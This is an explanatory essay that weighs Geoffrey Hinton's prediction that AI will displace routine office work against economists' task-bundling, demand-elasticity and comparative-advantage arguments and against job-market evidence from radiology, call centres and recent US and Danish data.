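# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI will replace routine intellectual work as machines replaced muscle

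## What Hinton claims and how he argues for it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who spent about fifty years developing artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. These computer systems learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, loosely as a brain does. He is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, as Callaway notes in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). He argues that AI will replace routine mental work as the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced physical labour, and that most of the people it displaces will find no comparable work to move to.

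Hinton joined Google at 65, after it bought a small company that he had set up with two of his students, and he left in 2023. CBS News, in *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google to talk about the tech's potential dangers* (2023), gave the reason that most people remember. But in remarks that Fortune reported in September 2025, Hinton said he left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as before and wanted to retire. Since he was leaving anyway, he said, he could talk about the risks. He has said elsewhere that only the exact timing of his departure had to do with being able to speak freely, at a conference at MIT.

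Hinton calls the work at risk *mundane intellectual labour*, meaning routine mental work such as answering complaint letters, handling calls or preparing legal files. He fears *technological unemployment*, the joblessness that results when machines replace workers faster than other work appears for them. Much of the dispute about his claim depends on the difference between a *task*, which is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, and a *job*, the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A machine can take over a task without eliminating the job. The remedy interviewers most often raise with him is a *universal basic income* (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work.

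### The claim from 2023 to 2026

Jobs were a secondary topic when Hinton first went public. On 1 May 2023, in the New York Times interview with Cade Metz that announced his departure from Google, he said that AI took away drudge work and might take away more than that. By October he was blunter, telling the CBS programme 60 Minutes that he feared a whole class of people would find themselves unemployed (Fortune, 2023).

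Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, dates a change of mind to April 2025, when Hinton told CBS that he was now worried about people losing their jobs. That date is hard to reconcile with his remark of October 2023. He had probably held the worry for some time and came to give it more weight. In December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he already listed the replacement of "lots of jobs" first among short-term risks, ahead of fake videos and cyber-attacks.

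Hinton made the case at length in June 2025 on The Diary of a CEO, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett (transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025). When Bartlett asked whether huge job displacement was more probable than not, Hinton in effect said it definitely was, and added that he would be terrified if he worked in a call centre. Asked when it would happen, he said it was already beginning. His evidence was thin. He cited an article in The Atlantic about graduates struggling to find work, and thought AI might partly explain their difficulty.

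In November 2025, in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, Hinton said it seemed very likely "to a large number of people" that AI would cause massive unemployment. He accepted that AI would create some new jobs but expected far fewer than would be lost, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). In his TIME essay of 11 December, *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), Hinton wrote that AI was perhaps comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but happening on a much faster timescale". On 28 December he told CNN that AI could already replace jobs in call centres and would become able to replace many others in 2026 (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*).

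In early November 2026, Hinton was still warning of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and of society "being torn apart", as TechRadar quoted him in *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026).

A few weeks earlier, Hinton had defended his forecasting record against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. (Critics often cite Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists.) Hinton replied in The Guardian that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, as Constantin recounts in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). That exchange concerned his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The same defence does not apply to his claim about jobs, because he did predict that mass displacement was more likely than not.

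### The argument, step by step

Hinton argues in conversation, by example, and has not set the case out formally. Assembled mainly from the June 2025 interview, it runs like this:

1. The machines of the Industrial Revolution made strong muscles worth little. A machine digs ditches much better than a person can, so digging them by hand is no longer a job.
2. AI does the same to mundane intellectual labour.
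3. Earlier technologies left people with other work to do. An AI that can do all routine thinking can also do the routine jobs that might have replaced the old ones.
4. In the jobs that remain, one person with an AI assistant does the work of several.
5. In most of those jobs, demand for the work will not grow enough to keep the same number of people busy.
6. So employers will need far fewer people for this kind of work, and most of those who lose it will not find a new job that AI cannot also do.

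The comparison with muscle is older than the field of AI. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. He wrote that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, because no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. Like Hinton, Wiener made an exception for the highly skilled. Good scientists and administrators might survive the second revolution, as good carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

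For decades afterwards, office employment grew as computers spread, so the comparison alone is not enough to establish Hinton's claim. He also has to explain why AI will do what computers did not, and he does so in his reply to the story of the cash machine.

Hinton agrees with optimists that workers could move to other tasks when earlier machines took over part of their job, but he denies that this will happen again with AI. When banks installed cash machines, many tellers kept their jobs and, as he tells it, "just got to do more interesting things". They no longer had to count notes and could turn to other tasks, such as answering customers' questions. If AI can do all mundane intellectual labour, he asks, "what new jobs is it going to create?" A clerk who no longer writes letters has no similar work to move to if the same system also answers the phone, fills in the forms and prepares the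 files.

The reply holds only if AI can do all routine intellectual work. If AI can do nine tenths of the routine thinking in an office but the last tenth still needs a person, employers can build jobs around that tenth, much as banks did. Hinton offered Bartlett no separate evidence that AI will be able to do all of it. He inferred this from how fast the systems have been improving.

Hinton uses his niece's work to illustrate how AI changes an existing job. She answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading each complaint, thinking about how to reply and writing the letter. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the letter it drafts and occasionally tells it to revise, which takes five minutes. She can therefore answer five times as many letters, so Hinton concludes that the health service needs "five times fewer of her".

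If the number of complaints stays the same, the arithmetic is right and four posts in five would be surplus. Complaints are a well-chosen example because patients do not complain more when replies become quicker to write. But Hinton observed only the time saved. He inferred the loss of posts, and did not say that the health service had let anybody go. The story also covers only one task, so if his niece spends part of her week on something other than letters, the saving across her whole job is smaller than five to one.

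### Who keeps their work

Hinton thinks most jobs are like his niece's. He makes exceptions for health care, manual work such as plumbing, and very skilled work, each for a different reason.

Hinton makes an exception for health care because he thinks people would use much more of it if they could. If AI made doctors five times as efficient, he says, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price, and people would take it because there is "almost no limit" to how much they can absorb. Economists call such demand elastic. The exception doesn't cover every job in health care. His niece, who also works in the field, answers complaints, and patients don't need five times as many answers. The exception also assumes that a doctor with an AI assistant remains better than the AI alone. If that stopped being true, people could have all the extra care they wanted without any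 extra doctors.

Hinton thinks plumbers are safer from replacement because they work with their hands. He told Bartlett that it will be "a long time" before AI is as good as people at physical manipulation, and that he would advise children without family money to train as plumbers. He was still giving this advice in October 2026, on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions, but by then he put a rough limit of ten years on it. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, explains that robots may well learn to mend pipes one day, but that dexterity and adapting to real spaces are still much harder for machines than language or code. Hinton joked that AI would probably learn to host a podcast first.

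Hinton says you would have to be very skilled to have a job that AI couldn't just do, which comes close to defining very skilled work as work AI can't do. He sets that bar high, since his TIME essay ranked AI well below Newton or Shakespeare in creativity but already level with an average person. He doesn't expect the gap at the top to last, because he thinks much of creativity consists of seeing odd analogies, and AI systems have to find analogies to pack so much knowledge into a limited number of connections. He likes to tell how he asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy.

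Hinton's own research better illustrates what happens to skilled work in the meantime. Huxiu reports that he recently returned to an algorithm he had worked on thirty years ago and discussed a half-formed idea about it with a GPT model. The model found a problem, proposed an experiment, ran it on a small dataset and then a larger one, and had results within minutes. Previously, he would have asked a graduate student to write the code and waited a week. Hinton still chose the question and judged the answer, but the model did the student's share of the work, which is how students learn to become professors.

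### How fast and how far

Hinton expects AI to replace routine intellectual work quickly because of how fast it is improving. He told CNN that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In a few years, he said, it will be able to do software projects that now take a month of labour, "and then there'll be very few people" needed for them.

The seven-month figure matches one that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then worked out the length of task at which each AI model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster among the newest models. Hinton's extrapolation follows from the arithmetic, since going from a one-hour task to a working month of 160 hours takes a little over seven doublings,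 or about four and a quarter years at his rate.

The trend's implications for employment are less clear. A 50% success rate is low by an employer's standards, and the tasks that models can complete more reliably are much shorter. METR's tasks also came with clear instructions and a clear test of success, while a job usually includes working out what needs doing. The trend is good evidence that AI will take over more and longer tasks, but concluding that "very few people" will be needed also requires assuming that little else in the job needs a person.

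Hinton states the claim with varying strength. In the June 2025 interview, he said that for mundane intellectual labour "AI is just going to replace everybody", but he qualified "everybody" in the next sentence. He said the change may well take the form of fewer people using AI assistants, with one person and an assistant doing what ten people did before. In TIME, he wrote more cautiously that AI will "likely" replace "most jobs" of this kind. His strongest version, quoted in eWeek's *A Stark Warning*, is that AI will make human intelligence "more or less irrelevant", with no restriction to mundane work.

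Hinton's examples support only the weaker version, since his niece still checks the letters and even the ditch-digging machine has a driver. That version is still a serious claim, because an office that keeps one clerk in five, or one in ten, has lost most of its staff. But it leaves open what happens to the clerks who lose their jobs, so it depends much more than the strong version on his view that there will be few new jobs.

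Hinton also makes a separate, much larger claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at almost everything. He expects it to come later and to end all the exceptions, including doctors and plumbers. When Bartlett asked what would remain once machines had replaced intelligence as well as muscle, Hinton said that maybe some kinds of creativity would for a while, but "the whole idea of super intelligence is nothing remains". In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, though he allowed that it might take 50. He said that if such systems still worked for people, everyone would get plenty of goods and services for very little effort.

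None of this has to happen for his claim about routine work to be true. AI could replace call-centre workers without being superintelligent, or even better than the average clerk. Nor can a reader who thinks superintelligence is likely infer from that what will happen to paralegals in 2027.

Hinton puts little trust in long forecasts, including his own. He told Sanders that predicting the course of AI is like driving in fog, where you can see clearly for 100 yards but see nothing at 200. "We can see clearly for a year or two," he said, but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". This is hard to reconcile with his ten-year recommendation of plumbing, unless the recommendation is a bet, as he calls it. His claim can also be checked only partly, because in these interviews he gave no unemployment rate for mass joblessness and no year by which it should have come. He did commit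 himself to the direction of change, the kinds of work that go first, and the view that the losses have already begun.

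## Why many economists expect jobs to change rather than vanish

Some of Hinton's critics say a computer scientist is the wrong person to ask about employment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, made this argument on X in April 2026. "I love Geoff," LeCun (2026) wrote, but he said Hinton understood "even less than Dario" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, referring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He told readers to listen instead to economists such as Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he added that there is "nothing qualitatively different" about this revolution, and that new technologies have usually taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains.

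Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. beSpacific (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, taken around June 2026, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. A month later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement called *We Must Act Now*. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) names Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, as a co-organiser. Fortune (2026) printed the statement, which, much like Hinton, warns of a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", over a much shorter time, with a risk of "large-scale job displacement". Acemoglu joined the call, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* lists LeCun among the backers.

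The statement describes a risk rather than making a forecast, so someone who signed it can still think Hinton is probably wrong. The economists who think so have arguments that would hold even if AI became very capable.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong argue that it is often hard to take a task out of a job. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, they write that most jobs are "bundles of tasks that must be performed together", a line that Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes in answer to Hinton. To save a salary, an employer has to separate out the automated task and find someone else to do the rest of the job, which can cost more than it saves. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, attributes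 this bundling to the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. For example, a shop manager who orders the stock learns what to order by being on the shop floor.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do it alone while a person does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over one and the job narrows. People then lose work if customers don't buy much more when the product gets cheaper. If the tasks are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job but can't replace them.

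Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a similar point. He said in July 2026 that a job "has a purpose and that purpose has many tasks", and that the purpose remains when some of the tasks go (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*). Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and would rather the public didn't fear AI, so the economists' version deserves more weight.

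Hinton can reply that his examples are weak bundles, jobs whose tasks are easy to separate. Garicano agrees that some work is at risk. He thinks AI is already crossing what he calls the "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which it can finish a task alone, for single, well-defined tasks that are easy to check. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives the example of a junior lawyer drafting a routine contract clause, which is very close to what Hinton means by mundane intellectual labour. But while Hinton sees his niece's job as typical, Garicano expects only a few per cent of jobs to be fully automated, and most careers to mix thinking with social and physical work.

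The tasks bundled into a job can also be separated. Garicano regards this as the real threat. If coordination gets cheaper, AI takes over more of the tasks, and many people could do the smaller job that remains, so its pay collapses. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Firms can hand AI a run of neighbouring steps as a single chain, and it may be profitable to include a step that people do relatively better, because taking it out would break the chain. Hinton's niece already works this way, since she checks only the finished letter.

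Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. This fits Hinton's account of his own research, in which he still had a role but the graduate student didn't.

Even for a weak bundle, the size of the loss depends on how much of the job AI does. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives the human labour needed per unit of output as 1 − (1 − *v*)*a*, where *a* is the share of tasks that a firm gives to AI and *v* is the time a person spends checking and correcting, as a fraction of the time the work used to take. The complaint letters used to take 25 minutes and now take 5, so *v* is 0.2. If Hinton's niece did nothing but write letters, *a* would be 1 and the health service would need a fifth of the labour. If letters filled half her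 week, it would need 60%.

### When cheaper work means more work

Hinton's arithmetic also depends on the amount of work staying the same. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models what happens when that amount changes. Suppose each worker produces A units and earns a wage w. If labour is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on their savings, a unit sells for p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, so the industry employs L = D(p)/A workers.

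If AI raises output per worker k-fold and wages stay the same, the price falls to 1/k of what it was. How much more people buy depends on the *demand elasticity*, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant as the price drops, customers buy k^e times as much. Each worker now makes k times as much, so employment is multiplied by k^e ÷ k, or k^(e−1).

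The third column of this table shows the rule's results for k = 5, as in the complaint letters. The last column shows what happens if labour was only half the original cost and the other half doesn't fall.

| Elasticity (e) | Amount sold, if labour is the whole cost | Jobs left, if labour is the whole cost | Jobs left, if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% | 26% |
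| 1 | 5 times | 100% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% | 43% |

Demand for replies to complaint letters would hardly grow if each reply took less time to write. Hinton treats health care as an exception, where the same number of doctors would provide five times as much care. He therefore already accepts the economists' argument that growing demand can preserve jobs, but disagrees with them about how many kinds of work are like health care rather than complaint letters.

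The last column supports Hinton's claim. When labour is half the cost, a fivefold gain in output per worker cuts the price by only 40%, so elasticity would have to be above 3 to save every job. The price falls by less if firms keep some of the savings as profit. If they keep all of the savings, the price doesn't fall, and a fifth of the jobs remain whatever the elasticity.

Bessen tested the idea on the machines Hinton compares AI to. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so making it took roughly three times as much labour as before. Power looms ruined many hand weavers, but employment in the industry grew for generations.

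When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for clothes they badly need. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, then curtains, and eventually they have about as much cloth as they want. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and the elasticities for steel and cars also fell. Once demand was saturated, further productivity gains reduced employment. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that fall.

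This history weakens Hinton's comparison, because the machines that replaced muscle in weaving created weaving jobs for a long time. It also weakens his argument from speed, because, as Bessen points out, faster technical change makes employment grow faster if demand is elastic. The number of paralegals, one of Hinton's own examples, rose while software that searches legal documents spread.

But Bessen attaches two conditions. The first is that machines do only part of the work. If AI replaces people completely, even highly elastic demand for the product no longer helps them. Complete replacement has been very rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. The second is that his analysis covers only the next ten or twenty years, because markets may saturate after that. They could saturate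 sooner if AI cuts costs as fast as Hinton expects, though the cotton market took more than a century.

### New tasks, and whether there is another refuge

People who lose their jobs in one industry can find work in another, often doing things that nobody did before. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale have modelled employment as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the creation of new tasks for them. In their model, automation reduces the demand for labour only when it outpaces the creation of new tasks. Autor's *LAIbor Economics* (2026), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, also treats automation and new tasks as separate forces. Autor and his colleagues had earlier estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

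Past forecasts of mass unemployment mostly missed the new jobs that later appeared, because nobody could name them in advance. The economics blogger Noah Smith cites digital media marketing and dance therapy as examples in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Hinton's question about AI, "what new jobs is it going to create?", would have been just as hard to answer in 1950.

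Hinton's answer is that workers could move from farms to factories and then into services over two centuries because machines supplied only strength, while many of the later jobs needed judgement, language or some schooling. A power loom couldn't keep the mill's accounts, and someone had to watch it for broken threads. If AI can do the thinking as well, new tasks may be open to people only for a short time. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, allowed for this in a speech, saying that AI will spur new tasks that humans will perform, "at least initially" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

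People who lose routine intellectual work to AI could still move into other jobs. One option is skilled manual work, which Hinton himself recommends and which would partly reverse the earlier move from manual to intellectual work. Another is work that depends on trust or authority. Garicano argues that AI can't easily hold authority, because someone has to be liable when a contract is broken, and because people who can't judge a decision want to know that the process was fair. He expects such work to keep a double-digit share of all jobs. These options may not be as good as the intellectual work people took up when machines replaced muscle. Clerks would need years to become good plumbers, and if many did, plumbers' pay would fall.

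Acemoglu doubts that change on this scale is close. He estimates that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, and that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.55% over ten years, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argues that automation pays only when the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker, and that fitting it into a business also costs money. But cheaper and more reliable AI would make more tasks profitable to automate, so the 5% estimate is a weak guide to later decades.

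Low productivity forecasts are hard to reconcile with Hinton's claim. When Hinton left Google in 2023, the economist Dean Baker argued in *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* that if AI takes over as much work as Hinton fears, each remaining worker must be producing far more. An opinion piece in Common Dreams adds that hardly any major forecaster expects this. The US Congressional Budget Office projects productivity growth of 1.5% a year over the next decade.

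If the economy grew as the budget office expects but needed a tenth fewer workers at the end of the decade, productivity would have to grow by about 2.6% a year. It grew almost as fast from 1947 to 1973, by 2.4% a year, without mass unemployment, because output grew as well. Hinton's forecast therefore requires a productivity boom, but a boom alone would not be enough to make it come true.

### Better at everything, but not available for everything

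Even if AI became better than people at every task, many economists would still expect people to have work, because of *comparative advantage*. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would, even if somebody else does it better.

In Smith's example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it on the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient. This works only because computing power is limited and people don't need any of it to do their jobs.

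The argument is a much better reason to expect people to keep working than to expect their pay to hold up. If computing power in Smith's example became so plentiful that its best alternative use was worth only $50, an AI appointment would cost about $50, and a human doctor who provides a fifth as much value in an hour could charge about $10. She would still have a comparative advantage and could find patients, but she would probably do something else or stop working. Wiener's labourer with a pick and shovel was in the same position when competing with the steam shovel.

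*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a numerical model in which AI can lower wages or eliminate jobs. In one scenario, the arrival of AI lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, but nobody loses a job. In another, where people have an alternative worth 1 and won't work for less, the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. The same change can therefore result in the mass unemployment Hinton describes or in a fall in wages, depending on what people have to fall back on.

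*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a scenario in which computing costs fall fourfold every year. At that rate, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The paper also notes that better models may need much more computing power, which would slow the fall. Smith argues that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant, since a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and bid its price back up. He worries more that AI could compete with people for resources, as motor vehicles did with horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them once motor vehicles made better use of the land and labour needed to keep them. Because people and data centres both need energy, Smith favours legal limits on how much of it AI can use.

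### If AI can do all of it

A few economists assume that AI will be able to do everything. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical and social work, using a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. (He sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.) He divides work into *bottlenecks*, such as producing food and energy, which are necessary for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay the same size while everything else expands.

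In this model, AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, though some people may do it too. The number of people is fixed while computing power keeps growing, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back everything else, and at some point automating it becomes worthwhile. This happens even though comparative advantage would suggest leaving some bottlenecks entirely to people. Some supplementary work may stay human permanently.

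Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker saves computing power that has other uses. But nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work by computer. Wages stop growing with the economy, and the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero. This contradicts Smith's hope that people would keep earning more in a society made rich by AI. Restrepo's title comes from his observation that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in that world "we would not be missed".

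Yet he also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also need land or energy, they must outbid the AI economy for it, and their old wages are no longer guaranteed. The result also applies only to workers' total pay, which can rise while clerks lose most of theirs.

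Restrepo's model can't be used to test Hinton's forecast of unemployment, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. In the model, automation comes gradually if computing power is scarce, which gives people time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and firms are only waiting for AI to become capable enough, each advance can eliminate a whole type of work at once, and wages drop suddenly when the last task open to people with a given skill is automated. Hinton's expectations are much closer to the second case.

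Others question whether everything will be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on an old observation in robotics that seeing, moving and handling things, though easy for people, take far more computing power than logic or mathematics. If the gap is large enough, Hinton's advice about plumbing may be better than he thinks, because people could keep essential physical work for a very long time, along with a significant share of national income.

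In a 2024 paper on possible transitions to human-level AI, Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and suppose that AI learns to do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can keep rising indefinitely. If task complexity has a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment in the machines and buildings that make labour useful. Hinton assumes there is such a limit when he says that with superintelligence "nothing remains". His claim about routine work requires only that AI move on to harder tasks faster than most people can.

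## What the job market shows so far

The ten years Hinton allowed for his 2016 forecast about radiologists have passed, so it is the only one of his job predictions that anyone can check.

### Radiology: losing a task, keeping the job

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted in Chicago Booth Review. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

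Christoph Herpfer, a health economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that the United States now has about 10% more active radiologists than it had then, and that it is short of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed him for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

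In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI in future. That explanation fits what he said about deep learning doing better, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if they would have too little left to do once they no longer analysed images.

He was much more accurate about the technology. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, interim results showed that AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

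After a 44% cut in reading work, screening would have to grow by almost 80% to keep the same readers busy. That is unlikely, because the number of women due for screening doesn't depend on how quickly someone can read a mammogram. By Hinton's reasoning, some of those readers are no longer needed. But radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures, and Herpfer argues that they spend the time they save on this other work.

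Radiology is a poor guide to office work, though. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be held responsible for a tumour that an AI missed. A company needs no such sign-off to automate a call centre. Demand for scans has also grown because Americans are older and more of them have insurance. Hinton now makes an exception for health care, so although his 2016 advice has proved wrong, the last ten years in radiology are consistent with his current view.

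### Call centres and law offices

The jobs that Hinton considers most at risk have less protection. In 2024 the US government projected that the number of customer service representatives, then about 2.8 million, would fall by 5% between 2023 and 2033, and that the number of paralegals would grow by 1%. Even a 5% fall over a decade is small compared with losing four jobs in five. These too are forecasts, and they predate the AI agents of 2026.

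Danish records show what had happened to jobs by the end of 2024. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations with high *exposure* to AI chatbots, including customer support, legal work and office clerking. Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and it does not by itself imply that jobs will disappear.

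The two economists linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Two years after the launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the eleven occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired, dismissed and employed people much as other workplaces did.

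In their survey, some 85% of users also said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which Hinton thinks bank tellers could do but workers replaced by AI can't. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. But few saved as much time as Hinton's niece, who saves four fifths of the time on every letter. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, only 19% of workers saved more than an hour a day, or about an eighth of a working day. The Danish results therefore don't show what an employer would do with a saving as large as hers.

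Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the firm began recruiting people for that work again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia scrapped plans to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the roles. Both firms overestimated the AI they had. A better system might have justified the cuts, so these reversals count against Hinton's timing more than against his argument.

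Companies' explanations for their own layoffs are weak evidence in either direction. The technology firms Snap and Block have blamed AI for cutting thousands of jobs, which sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while pushing AI, but blamed bureaucracy.

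### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people over 25 with a university degree, who do much of the country's intellectual work, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

Unemployment fell over the year because about a million fewer people were working or looking for work, which makes the fall less reassuring. The number of people in work also fell slightly, by 123,000. If the same share of adults had stayed in the labour force and none of the extra people had found jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%. Some of those people have retired, however, and even 5.1% would be far from what Hinton fears.

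Hiring is weak as well. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation, which would slow hiring with or without AI. Over the previous twelve months, the economy had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month, 30,000 of them in health care. Hinton would expect health care to hold up, but the ageing population could also explain its job growth.

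A total can also hide a shift from one kind of work to another. Since October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale have tracked this by comparing the mix of occupations with the mix when ChatGPT came out. They use a dissimilarity index, which gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. They calculate it by adding up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment and halving the sum.

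Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the US job market was mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* notes that this began before AI was widely used. A later update found that unemployed people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying out of work longer than before. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a further update, in which the Yale team still found no link between AI use and employment. The mix of jobs was changing much as it had when computers, and later the internet, came into use.

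The index is better at detecting an upheaval across the whole economy than the collapse of one occupation. If an occupation with 2% of all workers lost a fifth of them to other jobs, the index would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Call centres could therefore lose most of their workers over some time before the index moved much.

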